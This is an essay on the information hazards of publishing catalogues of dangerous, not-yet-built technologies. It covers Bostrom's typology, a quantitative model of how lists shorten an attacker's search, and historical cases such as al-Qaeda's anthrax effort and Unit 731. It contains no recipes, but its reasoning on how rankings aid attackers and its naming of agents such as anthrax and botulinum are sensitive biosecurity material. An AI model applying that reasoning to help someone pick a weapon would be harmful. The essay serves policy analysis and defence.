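# Information hazards of cataloguing dangerous technologies before they exist

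## What is an information hazard, and why might a list be one?

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and people who study biological weapons and other possible causes of mass catastrophe use it when they argue about what to publish. They argue, for example, about lists of dangerous technologies that nobody has built yet. Defenders want these lists so they can prepare, but an attacker could use them to get ideas.

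Suppose a planner in a defence ministry wants to know the worst technologies that could appear in the next thirty years. Forecasting that far ahead is ordinary, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), which runs to 2055, is public. This planner's list would be narrower and more dangerous. The planner asks biologists, physicists and computer scientists for the most destructive thing each can foresee, ranks the answers, and then has to decide who may read them. Keeping the list secret would leave vaccine makers, city health departments and the laboratories that might stumble on one of its items uninformed, but publishing it online would let anyone use it.

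The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, faced a milder version of this problem in 2018. It surveyed 45 defence, diplomatic, homeland security and intelligence organisations about threats that might arise in five years or more, and received about 210 answers. GAO condensed these into 26 threats in *Long-Range Emerging Threats Facing the United States As Identified by Federal Agencies* (2018) and issued two versions of the report. The September version is marked SECRET//NOFORN, which bars foreign readers. The public December version keeps all 26 headings, with a few sentences on each, but omits the sensitive parts of the profiles, including material on the effects of particular threats.

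### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, counted as an information hazard any risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, when the information could do harm itself or help somebody else do harm. He sorted these hazards by the form in which the information is communicated, and three of his six forms matter for lists of technologies.

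A data hazard is a risk from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without such data. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard is the added risk from pointing at a potent idea or fact that is already public. For example, a country that talks constantly about defence against viruses may signal to an enemy that viruses make promising weapons, sparing the enemy a search through a very large number of options. A catalogue of unbuilt technologies will hold few data hazards, since the designs mostly do not exist. Its risks are mainly idea and attention hazards, so leaving out the blueprints does not make it safe.

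Bostrom set aside false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. This restriction is a little awkward for a forecast, since nobody can yet tell which of the planner's items are true, and some will probably turn out to be impossible. *What are information hazards?* (2020), an explainer from Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, suggests a way to handle this by defining a hazard as a risk judged in advance. By that definition, an author who describes a technology they have good reason to think dangerous has created an information hazard, even if the technology later proves harmless. The explainer's author added in the discussion below it that the harm need not outweigh the benefit, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

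Bostrom also left open whether studying a risk area does more harm than good. He allowed that it might, because a person who gets a good idea will want to share it. Still, he wrote, "one likes to believe" that such studies reduce risk on balance. He presented this as a hope, and did not try to establish how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He listed doing nothing as one possible response to an information hazard, and thought it the best one in many cases.

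### From a warning to a catalogue

A warning is usually about one line of research that somebody has noticed could end badly, and it goes to the people who ought to know. A hazard catalogue is a systematic list of dangerous technologies, including ones that do not yet exist. Its compilers work through a whole field and ask the same questions about every entry, so that they can compare the entries and often rank them. Planners most want this comparison, which is new information even when every entry was already public.

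The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) is one such catalogue. The US Department of Defense asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to assess how an attacker might misuse the engineering of living organisms. A committee judged a dozen capabilities on four factors: how usable the technology is, how well the product would work as a weapon, what the attacker would need, and what defenders could do about it. It then ranked the capabilities.

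How risky a catalogue is depends on four properties, namely its coverage, its ranking, its technical detail and its readership.

A list with wide coverage saves work for both defenders and attackers, but its gaps can be informative too. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) urges software makers to publish lists of the ways someone might attack their products, but concedes that a list which omits a real threat makes the mistake public. This is a bigger problem for software, which is already in use, than for technologies that are decades away. But if a catalogue guides a country's defence spending, a careful reader can work out from the gaps which threats the country is not funding defences against.

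Ranking condenses all this into something a hurried reader can use. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, opened *New report spotlights top synthetic biology threats*, its article on the National Academies' work, with the three capabilities of greatest concern, and called the five-tier ranking chart the report's centrepiece. The bottom of a ranking is useful too. The committee put human gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread by inheritance) there because an attacker would have to wait for generations of people to have children. Reading this can save defenders money and keep attackers from wasting years on gene drives.

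Compilers can control a list's technical detail more easily than its other properties. The National Academies described the misuses in their report as "neither comprehensive nor enabling" in the information given. The committee also tabulated the bottlenecks that hold each capability back and the scientific developments that would ease them. Defenders need such a table to know when to start worrying. It contains no recipe, but a patient adversary could watch for the same developments, so compilers who leave out methods must still decide how much detail to include.

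The committee kept classified material out of its deliberations so that a wider community could join the discussion during the study and afterwards. Without intelligence on who might attack, however, it could not estimate how likely any harm was, and it left the Defense Department to combine the ranking with secret information later. Some compilers write mainly for the public. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, set out scenarios in which AI kills all or almost all humans. They published the scenarios because large institutions need public support before they take certain preventive steps, and a secret catalogue could not have built that support.

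### Who might read it

Whether an entry is dangerous depends a good deal on who has it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program.

A capable state, with its laboratories, money and trained staff, will find many of the entries unaided. But it may lack confidence that an expensive line of work will succeed, and a rival's catalogue amounts to a free expert opinion on that question.

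Terrorist groups have the intent and sometimes the money, but they tend to be short of equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down. A catalogue supplies neither, though it may help a group choose where to direct its resources.

Lone individuals are the hardest readers to judge. In *Who would destroy the world?*, a 2016 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Émile Torres described "idiosyncratic agents" who want to kill as many people as possible before they die. Most such people have no relevant skill, but a few might. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the biologist Kevin Esvelt estimated that more than a thousand individuals could assemble a virus once researchers had publicly identified it as capable of causing a pandemic. He warned that one person with a list of such viruses could start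 several pandemics at once. On this view, a skilled individual lacks only the knowledge of which virus to pick. However, the estimate concerns named viruses with published sequences. An entry as broad as "engineered bacteria" would help the same person much less.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares states and individuals using a simple model that treats a biological attack as a chain of independent steps. More powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but weak actors greatly outnumber them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a state has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, an individual has a 30 per cent chance, and there are a thousand such individuals for each state. Each actor tries once.

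| Steps in the chain | State's chance of success | One individual's chance | Likelier source of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 35 per cent | about 6 in a million | the state, by about 59 to 1 |
| 2 | 81 per cent | 9 per cent | the individuals together, by about 111 to 1 |

The model's general result follows the same pattern. Powerful actors are the more likely culprits when the chain of steps is long, but weaker actors become more likely than them as it gets shorter. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one holds actors back the most. Deciding what to build is one of the steps, and a catalogue can remove it. Removing it matters greatly if that decision was the hard part, but rather little if the hard part is the laboratory work that follows.

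Well-meaning scientists also read catalogues, when they have access to them. They have the skill to make something dangerous but may not realize that a planned experiment could produce it, and their profession rewards them for publishing whatever they find.

Defenders have little time and money, so they need to set priorities. Many of them work outside government, in hospitals, companies and universities, and lack the clearance to read a secret list.

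### Earlier defence, guided attack and accidents

A planner has to weigh the years defenders might gain from the catalogue against the help an attacker might get from it. Both are uncertain, and the gain also depends on whether defenders can do anything useful with a list.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *The four pillars* (2025) that listing the kinds of pathogen and preparing medicines for each is a good way to tackle natural disease but "ultimately doomed against a determined adversary", who can choose something that is not on the list. He notes that most such lists would have missed mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules used by all known life. He would rather spend the money on respirators, air filtration and other defences that work whatever the pathogen is. In a later essay, *How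 I think about catastrophic biological risk*, he mentions further cases of broken assumptions about pathogens that he "won't describe publicly".

If Snyder-Beattie is right, a detailed biological catalogue provides less safety than the planner hopes but is just as useful to an attacker. However, he treats mirror bacteria as a rare exception that does deserve a specific response, and somebody had to name them before anyone could respond. His argument also does not carry over directly to other fields, where a general defence may not exist.

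Accidents further complicate the decision about whether to publish, because both secrecy and openness can cause them. People may build something dangerous by accident if nobody has warned them, which Lewis and colleagues count among the drawbacks of secrecy. But a published entry may prompt a careless reader to try out the technology it describes. *Unmet Expectations* (2025), a survey of life scientists, follows the World Health Organization in including accidental misuse among the risks of sharing research.

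The mousepox case of 2001 shows how hard it is to separate information that warns researchers from information that helps someone do harm. Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse numbers altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result raised fears that a similar change might defeat the smallpox vaccine. The team published the result, and according to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government judged publication safer largely because another group might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without considering the consequences. Critics answered that the paper could only help someone who wanted to do harm. Other scientists at the same institution objected that the result had been predictable and that the team should never have attempted the work. If they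 were right that it was predictable, a catalogue compiled in 2000 could have included it, and the mousepox team would have been among the people who most needed to read it.

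## How can a list of public facts help an attacker?

A hazard catalogue can help an attacker even if every entry is already public, because it shows the attacker where to look. An attacker seeking the most effective way to do harm faces what Bostrom called a "vast search task". The more accurately defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more they shorten that search for an attacker who reads their conclusions.

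### The search in numbers

Suppose an attacker can think of 1,000 possible ways to cause a catastrophe, or avenues, and only 4 of them are potent. The attacker does not know which 4, and tries the avenues one at a time in random order. The potent avenues divide the other 996, the duds, into five groups: those before the first potent avenue, those between the first and the second, and so on up to those after the fourth. Because the order is random, all five groups have the same average size, 996/5, or about 199. The attacker therefore succeeds at about the 200th try on average. For N avenues of which k are potent, the average number of tries is (N + 1)/(k + 1).

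If the attacker has a list of 20 avenues that includes all 4 potent ones, the formula becomes 21/5, or about 4 tries. The list contains no instructions or secrets, but it makes the search nearly 50 times shorter.

Nobody attempts 200 weapons programmes, so it also helps to ask how an attacker would fare with the money and time for only three.

| What the attacker has to go on | Average tries to reach a potent avenue | Chance of reaching one within three tries |
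|---|---|---|
| No list | 200 | 1.2 per cent |
| 20 entries, including all 4 potent avenues | 4 | 51 per cent |
| 20 entries, including only 1 potent avenue | 10 or 11 | 15 per cent |
| 100 entries, including all 4 potent avenues | 20 | 12 per cent |

Even a poor list helps an attacker. A list that misses three of the four real dangers still makes an attacker about twelve times as likely to find one within three attempts.

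Kevin Esvelt described a real search of this kind to a US congressional subcommittee. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, Esvelt (2021) wrote that nature contains millions of viruses, of which probably only a few hundred could cause a pandemic. With round numbers of 3 million and 300, the formula gives an average of about 10,000 tries. Leading scientists had already spent well over $100 million on the search without finding what he considered a truly credible threat. He concluded that small malicious groups probably could not find such a virus by themselves.

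### What a compiler adds to public facts

Most of the saving in the example comes from selection, which cuts the 1,000 avenues to 20. Ranking those 20 saves at most about three more tries on average, but it matters most to the attackers with the fewest resources. An attacker who can make only one attempt has a 20 per cent chance of picking a potent avenue from the unranked list, and is certain to pick one from the ranked list if the compilers have correctly put a potent avenue at the top.

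A compiler may also connect facts that nobody had put side by side, and AI models can now do some of this work. If a weapon depends on two facts from different fields, an attacker has to find the right pair, and 1,000 facts make 499,500 pairs. Lewis and colleagues compared such cases to a puzzle in which a piece is less hazardous when many of the others are still unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. By this reasoning, an entry that supplies the last missing connection could be dangerous even if all its facts came from textbooks. Under American classification rules, a compilation can be classified even when its parts are not.

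The horsepox case shows how such a connection can spread. Researchers had built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. Specialists already knew this was possible because others had assembled far larger genomes, as Esvelt (2018) pointed out in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. Most people would not have connected that earlier, harmless work with dangerous viruses, but news articles about horsepox then spelled out the connection. Esvelt argued that each citation of a public hazard adds a little to the harm by making the details easier to find, so he left the citations out of his own passage on the subject. A catalogue's compilers would find this hard to do because readers want to check the evidence for each entry.

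Finally, a list carries the endorsement of the people who signed it. An attacker who dropped an idea years ago as far-fetched may take it more seriously after seeing it on a list from a national academy. Esvelt argued that malicious actors will not bother to make a virus unless they are at least marginally confident that it would cause a pandemic, and he compared the laboratory experiments that provide such confidence to nuclear tests. Experimental results are much stronger evidence than a committee's opinion, so his argument applies less strongly to a catalogue. It is also unclear how far it has persuaded governments. BMJ Group (2023) reported that the US Agency for International Development had ended DEEP VZN, its $125 million programme to hunt for unknown viruses in wildlife, but the concern it described was that the work might accidentally start a pandemic.

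An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may also infer that it is valuable, as Bostrom warned. Lewis and colleagues made a similar point about public disputes over whether a paper should have been published, since everyone can learn from them which approaches the experts fear. So compilers who publish nineteen entries and announce that they have withheld a twentieth have still told attackers something about it, especially if the other nineteen make its subject easy to guess.

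### How attackers choose

Real attackers mostly choose familiar methods rather than picking at random. Shootings, bombings, suicide attacks and a handful of other methods make up the vast majority of terrorist attacks, according to Lawfare's *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation*, because many groups are reluctant to risk failure with something new. Such a group never searches for new methods, so a list that shortens the search does not help it. The list could affect the group only by persuading it to start searching. This is some cause for worry, because defences concentrate on familiar methods and a new one can therefore be very effective. According to Lewis and colleagues, for example, al-Qaeda began its biological programme in response to American concern about bioterrorism.

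GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, concluded in a study of terrorists' use of drones that groups innovate when their intent and technical capacity align. A catalogue might strengthen a group's intent, but it would do little for its capacity. No one knows how often the stronger intent would be enough to make a group innovate. *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, a US defence workshop report, describes innovation as a constant feature of terrorism but notes that little is known about how it happens.

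Expert attackers do not search at random either. A team of trained scientists might rule out 950 of the 1,000 avenues in an afternoon and keep all 4 potent ones among the remaining 50. Their search would then take about 10 tries without the list and about 4 with it, so the list would save them 6 tries, compared with 196 for the uninformed attacker. The uninformed attacker gains far more from the list but is also much less likely to be able to act on it. Lewis and colleagues nevertheless thought it risky to publicize even easily discovered ideas where there are many unsophisticated attackers, because many of them would not come up with the ideas alone.

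The model also treats potency as a fixed property of an avenue, when it depends on who is trying.

### Are ideas the bottleneck?

The best evidence that public facts are not enough to make a biological weapon comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists about what had held their programmes back. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that the hard part is expertise, much of it tacit knowledge, although many analysts assume that anyone with the materials, equipment and published science can make a biological weapon. The Soviet programme achieved less than might be expected from about sixty years of work and an estimated $35 billion. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $10 million over six years on biological weapons and failed.

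Introducing a set of reviews of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on bioweapons, Lynn Eden wrote that it may be "relatively easy to pick your poison", but that manufacturing it is very difficult (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). In an interview for Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that when the Soviet Union founded a new weapons facility in the 1970s, it recruited leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them, and the staff still needed about five years to learn the work. American scientists, who had no one to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that secrecy slows the work further, because a covert programme has to restrict what its members tell one another.

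If this is right, a list helps with the step that is already easy. The model can include this by giving a group one attempt to turn a potent avenue into a working weapon, with some chance of success.

| Chance that the group can finish the job | Chance of success without a list | Chance of success with the list of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 4 in 100,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

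The list makes both groups fifty times as likely to succeed. The incompetent group's chance is still very small, but the competent group's is alarming. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence suggests that nearly all terrorist groups have been no more capable than the incompetent group. This is a good reason not to panic about lists, but it does not show that they are harmless, because the danger comes from the few competent groups.

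Her findings also suggest that a capable group's first choice matters. She said in the interview that expertise with one biological agent does not carry over to another, so a group that fails and switches has to start again. If a wrong choice wastes five years, good advice at the start is valuable. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological programme failed while its chemical attacks succeeded, according to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. However, a catalogue would have helped the cult choose only if it had taken account of what the cult's people could do, and a ranking by destructive potential might well have misled them.

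It is uncertain how long the expertise barrier will last. Eden asked in 2016 whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims would still hold with new gene-editing tools. Revill and Jefferson (2023) think that information and communications technology has already partly eroded the barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees that new tools remove it because, as George Mason University (2024) summarized her argument, the tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. AI models have become far more capable since that summary was published in January 2024. Her evidence also comes from biology, and in a field like software, coming up with the idea may be a larger share of the work.

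### False and overrated entries

An attacker who believes a false entry in a catalogue may waste years on it. Overrated entries are probably common, especially in catalogues compiled from experts' first answers, because experts overrate threats when they answer quickly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said of course they could. When she asked him to talk her through the process, at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or another kind of specialist they would need, and by the end he had decided that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

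The search model gives a rough estimate of how much such mistakes would delay an attacker. If all 20 entries on the list are duds, an attacker who tries them all and then searches the other 980 avenues at random needs about 216 tries. This is only 16 more than with no list, because the attacker would have tried some of those duds anyway. Someone who can make only three attempts would waste all of them, but would have had only a 1.2 per cent chance of success without the list. Padding a good list with decoys is little better as a defence. With 80 duds added to the 20 entries, the attacker needs about 20 tries, still a tenth of the number needed without a list, while defenders who trust the list spend money preparing for 80 threats that do not exist.

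An exaggerated threat can still be dangerous. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence for safety. Lewis and colleagues report that other laboratories examined the organism that produced it and contradicted the claim about antitoxins. An attacker who had believed the original claim would have been wrong about the treatment, but would still have been pursuing a toxin so dangerous that governments control it.

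Failure does not reliably make people stop. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, concluded that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. A false entry may lead a group that would otherwise have kept using bombs to try the listed technology instead, and when the project fails, the group still has its laboratory, recruits and determination. If the compilers later discover the mistake, a public correction would stop defenders from wasting money, but it would also prompt the attackers to try something else.

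## Have public warnings drawn adversaries to new weapons?

Public warnings have drawn at least one adversary to a new weapon, by its own account. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. Writers tell similar stories about imperial Japan, Britain and the Soviet Union. The evidence for those stories is thinner, and in every case the adversary had other possible reasons to want the weapon.

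### Al-Qaeda and the 1999 memo

In November 1997 William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. On 15 April 1999, Zawahiri sent his message to Muhammad Atef, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee. Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons. In the text in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, he wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. He wanted Atef to look for a specialist, and he attached a list of further reading from Western books and journals.

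The message came to light after Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter who needed a replacement computer, bought two in Kabul for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal's (2004) summary of Cullison's article in The Atlantic, somebody had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell in November 2001, and one held nearly a thousand text documents. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that a US intelligence official confirmed al-Qaeda had apparently used the computer. Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no reason to mislead Americans, so the message is good evidence of what he believed. But he was also arguing for a project, and people who do that tend to simplify how they came to it.

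The two men started the programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Their first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed, could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the shortage of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in science, took over at a laboratory in Kandahar. Al-Qaeda abandoned the laboratory when the American-led invasion began in October 2001. There is no good evidence that Ahmed or Sufaat produced a weapon.

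Analysts disagree about how serious the effort was. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center describes it as a sophisticated project that Zawahiri ran personally and intended for a mass-casualty attack on the United States. An American commission found in 2005 that the project had got further than intelligence agencies first estimated. Both judgments are hard to reconcile with a budget of a few thousand dollars, unless most of the money came from elsewhere.

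Al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons also predated the memo. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work to a longstanding ambition, which bin Laden called a religious duty. When al-Qaeda's leaders formalized the organisation in the early 1990s, it already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center reports that the chemical and biological work escalated in the years after the group moved to Afghanistan in 1996. So Zawahiri's claim that "we" had been unaware of these weapons cannot be true of al-Qaeda as a whole, though it may have been true of him.

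It is also uncertain which warnings Zawahiri meant. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons at the University of Maryland, has pointed to Cohen's broadcast, and a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was allegedly found in Afghanistan. But Zawahiri mentioned neither Cohen nor any broadcast. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, thought Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway had aroused al-Qaeda's interest. Leitenberg and Tenet could both be right, because the attack also did much to alarm American officials.

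So Lewis and colleagues go beyond the evidence in claiming that American concern started the programme. More probably, the warnings led a group that already wanted weapons of mass destruction to pursue biological ones, by making them look easy to produce. The programme's tiny budget fits this reading. Zawahiri was most impressed by this supposed ease, but the warnings were wrong about it, at least for the people al-Qaeda managed to hire.

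### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

Lewis and colleagues' other example is Japan. On 17 June 1925, states signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that it did not in itself stop anyone from acquiring or stockpiling the weapons.

Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, reportedly became interested in biological weapons because the Geneva Protocol banned them. Modern Diplomacy's *Weak Biological Weapons Regulations During World War II* (2023) gives the usual account, that studying the Protocol inspired him. According to Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, he reasoned that a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw could benefit a country that wanted to expand.

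On Ishii's initiative, the Japanese army set up a research laboratory in Tokyo in 1932, and several secret units grew out of it, as *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* describes. Unit 731, near Harbin in occupied Manchuria, experimented on human beings. Johnson (2021) found that its researchers applied the results in the army's biological attacks during the war with China, including attacks on cities.

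The link between the treaty and the programme is much less certain. The accounts date from long after the event, and Lewis and colleagues take the story from another scholar, W. Seth Carus, rather than from anything Ishii wrote. Ishii also told his superiors that bacteria would cost less than conventional weapons, and from 1928 he travelled through Europe collecting foreign research on biological warfare. Someone that determined would probably have thought of the idea without the Protocol, although he may have taken the ban as a sign that the trip was worthwhile.

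Even so, this case resembles a hazard catalogue of unbuilt weapons more closely than the others do. When the Soviet Union began its biological programme in 1928, no other country had one, except possibly France. The diplomats in Geneva had therefore outlawed weapons that hardly existed, and an ambitious officer could infer from their text that serious governments expected such weapons to work.

They probably could not have avoided this, since a ban has to name what it bans. Zanders also credits the Protocol with making both kinds of weapon illegitimate, which laid the foundations for the later treaties to eliminate them. If Ishii did get the idea from the Protocol, that harm has to be weighed against a century of benefit.

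### Wickham Steed's allegations

A warning may also push the people it alarms towards the weapon. In the summer of 1934 Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of The Times, published an article called "Aerial warfare: secret German plans" in the magazine Nineteenth Century and After. He said he had obtained records of German research into biological weapons, including experiments that secret agents had carried out around the Paris Metro in July 1933, according to Airminded's *The Wickham Steed affair in popular culture*, by a historian of the period. The Spectator's *Poison Germs in War*, a contemporary summary, reported his conclusion that a department of the German War Office had been studying since 1931 how to attack the underground railways of Paris and London with germs or gas.

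The German government denied that the documents or the department existed and condemned the article as "a crime against Europe and humanity", in the words of *War Horrors*, a New Zealand newspaper report. On 4 July, a member of the House of Commons asked what the British government would do about the allegations (Hansard, 1934). Stanley Baldwin replied that he had seen them, that Germany had denied them, and that the government was constantly monitoring the vulnerability of London's underground railways anyway, as part of its work on air raids.

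British ministers had therefore noticed the article. Smithson notes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, a review published in November 2025, that Britain worked on biological weapons with the United States and Canada during the Second World War. Baldwin's answer gives little support for linking that work to the article. He treated the matter as part of a problem that officials were already studying, and eleven years of war and rearmament in Europe would have given Britain many other reasons to look into germ warfare.

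American weapons officials also knew of the article ten years later. George Merck cited it in his November 1944 history of the War Research Service, the American wartime agency for biological warfare, according to a University of Oxford catalogue entry that describes the article as highly sensational. His citation does not show that anybody started a programme because of the article.

Steed's documents may also have been false. But a government that believes a false report will respond as it would to a true one, so the case still helps show whether governments become interested in a weapon when they hear that a rival is.

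### American deception and the Soviet programme

In the Soviet case the information was certainly false, and it was passed in secret. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), written testimony for a congressional hearing, describes how in 1965 the FBI and the US Army began misleading Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and then destroyed its stockpile, but those running the deception used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that an offensive American programme was continuing under cover. Other parts of the government knew nothing about this. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

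At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which by Smithson's figures came to employ about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. From 1975 the programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and whose final text the Soviet Union had negotiated with the United States. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff 2000), named after Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet officer who passed on some of the false information, raised the possibility that American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

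The timing is suggestive, but nobody has found a trace of the deception on the Soviet side. Leitenberg reported that the available Central Committee documents never mention it. According to 2013 slides from CISSM, the University of Maryland's centre for security studies, no informant had heard of it either. After interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision. His 2012 history of the programme, written with Raymond Zilinskas, had left more room for doubt. It called the operation "a horrendous mistake", and FAS's review of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, explains that the operation may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped.

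This absence of evidence is less conclusive than it looks. The documents date from 1986 to 1992, about fifteen years or more after the decision. According to a National Defense University paper, the Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff made such decisions at the highest level, and the known informants lacked the clearance to learn about them. If false reports had influenced three or four men in 1971, historians could easily have missed it.

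There are better explanations, though. The Soviet programme had existed since 1928. In 1971 a group of scientists that included the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee proposing to use new genetic methods for weapons, and the CISSM slides attribute this to the parochial motive of winning resources for molecular genetics. The slides also suggest that the end of the American programme gave the Soviet Union a chance to gain an advantage. That motive counts against the deception theory, because Soviet leaders would have had to believe that the Americans really had stopped. KGB officers told scientists at the new institutes that the United States was doing the same work, but they never produced any evidence, so the claim looks more like an excuse for the Soviet work than a reason for it.

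Genuine American publications helped the Soviet programme more than the false messages did. Leitenberg testified that after 1945 the programme benefited from two books by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked in the American wartime programme. The Soviet programme also apparently copied weapon designs that the Pentagon had carelessly released in unclassified and declassified reports. When the US government moved to reclassify many documents in 2001, some had been in circulation for more than 35 years. According to Smithson, the motives for the Soviet build-up after the war included American publications on the potential usefulness of biological weapons and the discovery that the Western allies had been developing them.

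The designs were data hazards, and a warning can leave them out. Rosebury's books are a harder case because one of them, *Peace or Pestilence* (1949), was itself a warning, written as a plea to prevent biological warfare. Fifty years later it appeared on the reading list that Zawahiri sent to Atef. Neither the Soviets nor Zawahiri got the original idea from it, since the Soviet programme was already two decades old and Zawahiri had found the title in another book. But the book did give both of them material to read once they had begun to search.

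### Aum Shinrikyo and Iraq

Other groups became interested without any outside warning. Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, was considering murdering a lawyer who represented the families of cult members when he asked his disciples to name the most potent poison. One of them answered botulinum. The cult killed the lawyer by other means, but after it suffered a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, Asahara ordered his followers to acquire the toxin.

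This account comes from Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which drew on *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led that earlier study, which was based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. The interviewees were recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and the man who had run the biological work refused to take part, so their accounts may omit influences that only he knew about.

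The cult did eventually pay attention to American warnings. Fumihiro Joyu, one of its former leaders, told Danzig in 2008 that after his followers' repeated failures, Asahara decided Americans were deliberately exaggerating the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked. Bleek doubted that Washington had planned any such deception. Still, this is one recorded case in which an adversary tried to act on an idea and then stopped believing the warnings about it.

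Iraq falls somewhere between Aum and al-Qaeda. Smithson traces its germ warfare programme to local causes, including Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's belief that Israel and Iran would use unconventional weapons, and Iraq's success with chemical weapons in its war against Iran. An Iraqi professor supplied a proposal in the early 1980s. Nothing in this history depended on a foreign government publicising germ warfare.

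Yet when the microbiologist Rihab Taha took charge of the research team in 1984, one of her first acts was to order a survey of possible agents from the publications of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies arms and disarmament. This is very close to how defenders fear a hazard catalogue could be used. In the search model, the Iraqis had already decided to search, and an open reference work narrowed where they had to look. It may not have saved them much work, since Taha had a doctorate in microbiology and could have compiled much of the same list from scientific journals.

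### How much the record can show

The table grades the four cases in which writers have suggested that outside information aroused an adversary's interest.

| Case | Best evidence that the adversary noticed | Did it change the adversary's interest? | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda | Zawahiri's own private message | Probably, by directing it towards biology | Slightly: a small programme that failed |
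| Ishii | Later accounts | Possibly | Unclear: a huge programme that he might have started anyway |
| Steed and Britain | Baldwin's answer in Parliament | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Soviet deception | None from the Soviet side | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Two of the four cases rest on a first-hand document, and only Zawahiri's gives the warning as a reason for the interest. His programme is not known to have hurt anyone. Ishii's programme killed a great many people, but the evidence that outside information played any part in it is second-hand. The record therefore supports the claim that a warning can attract an adversary, but it contains no well-documented case of a warning leading to a successful attack.

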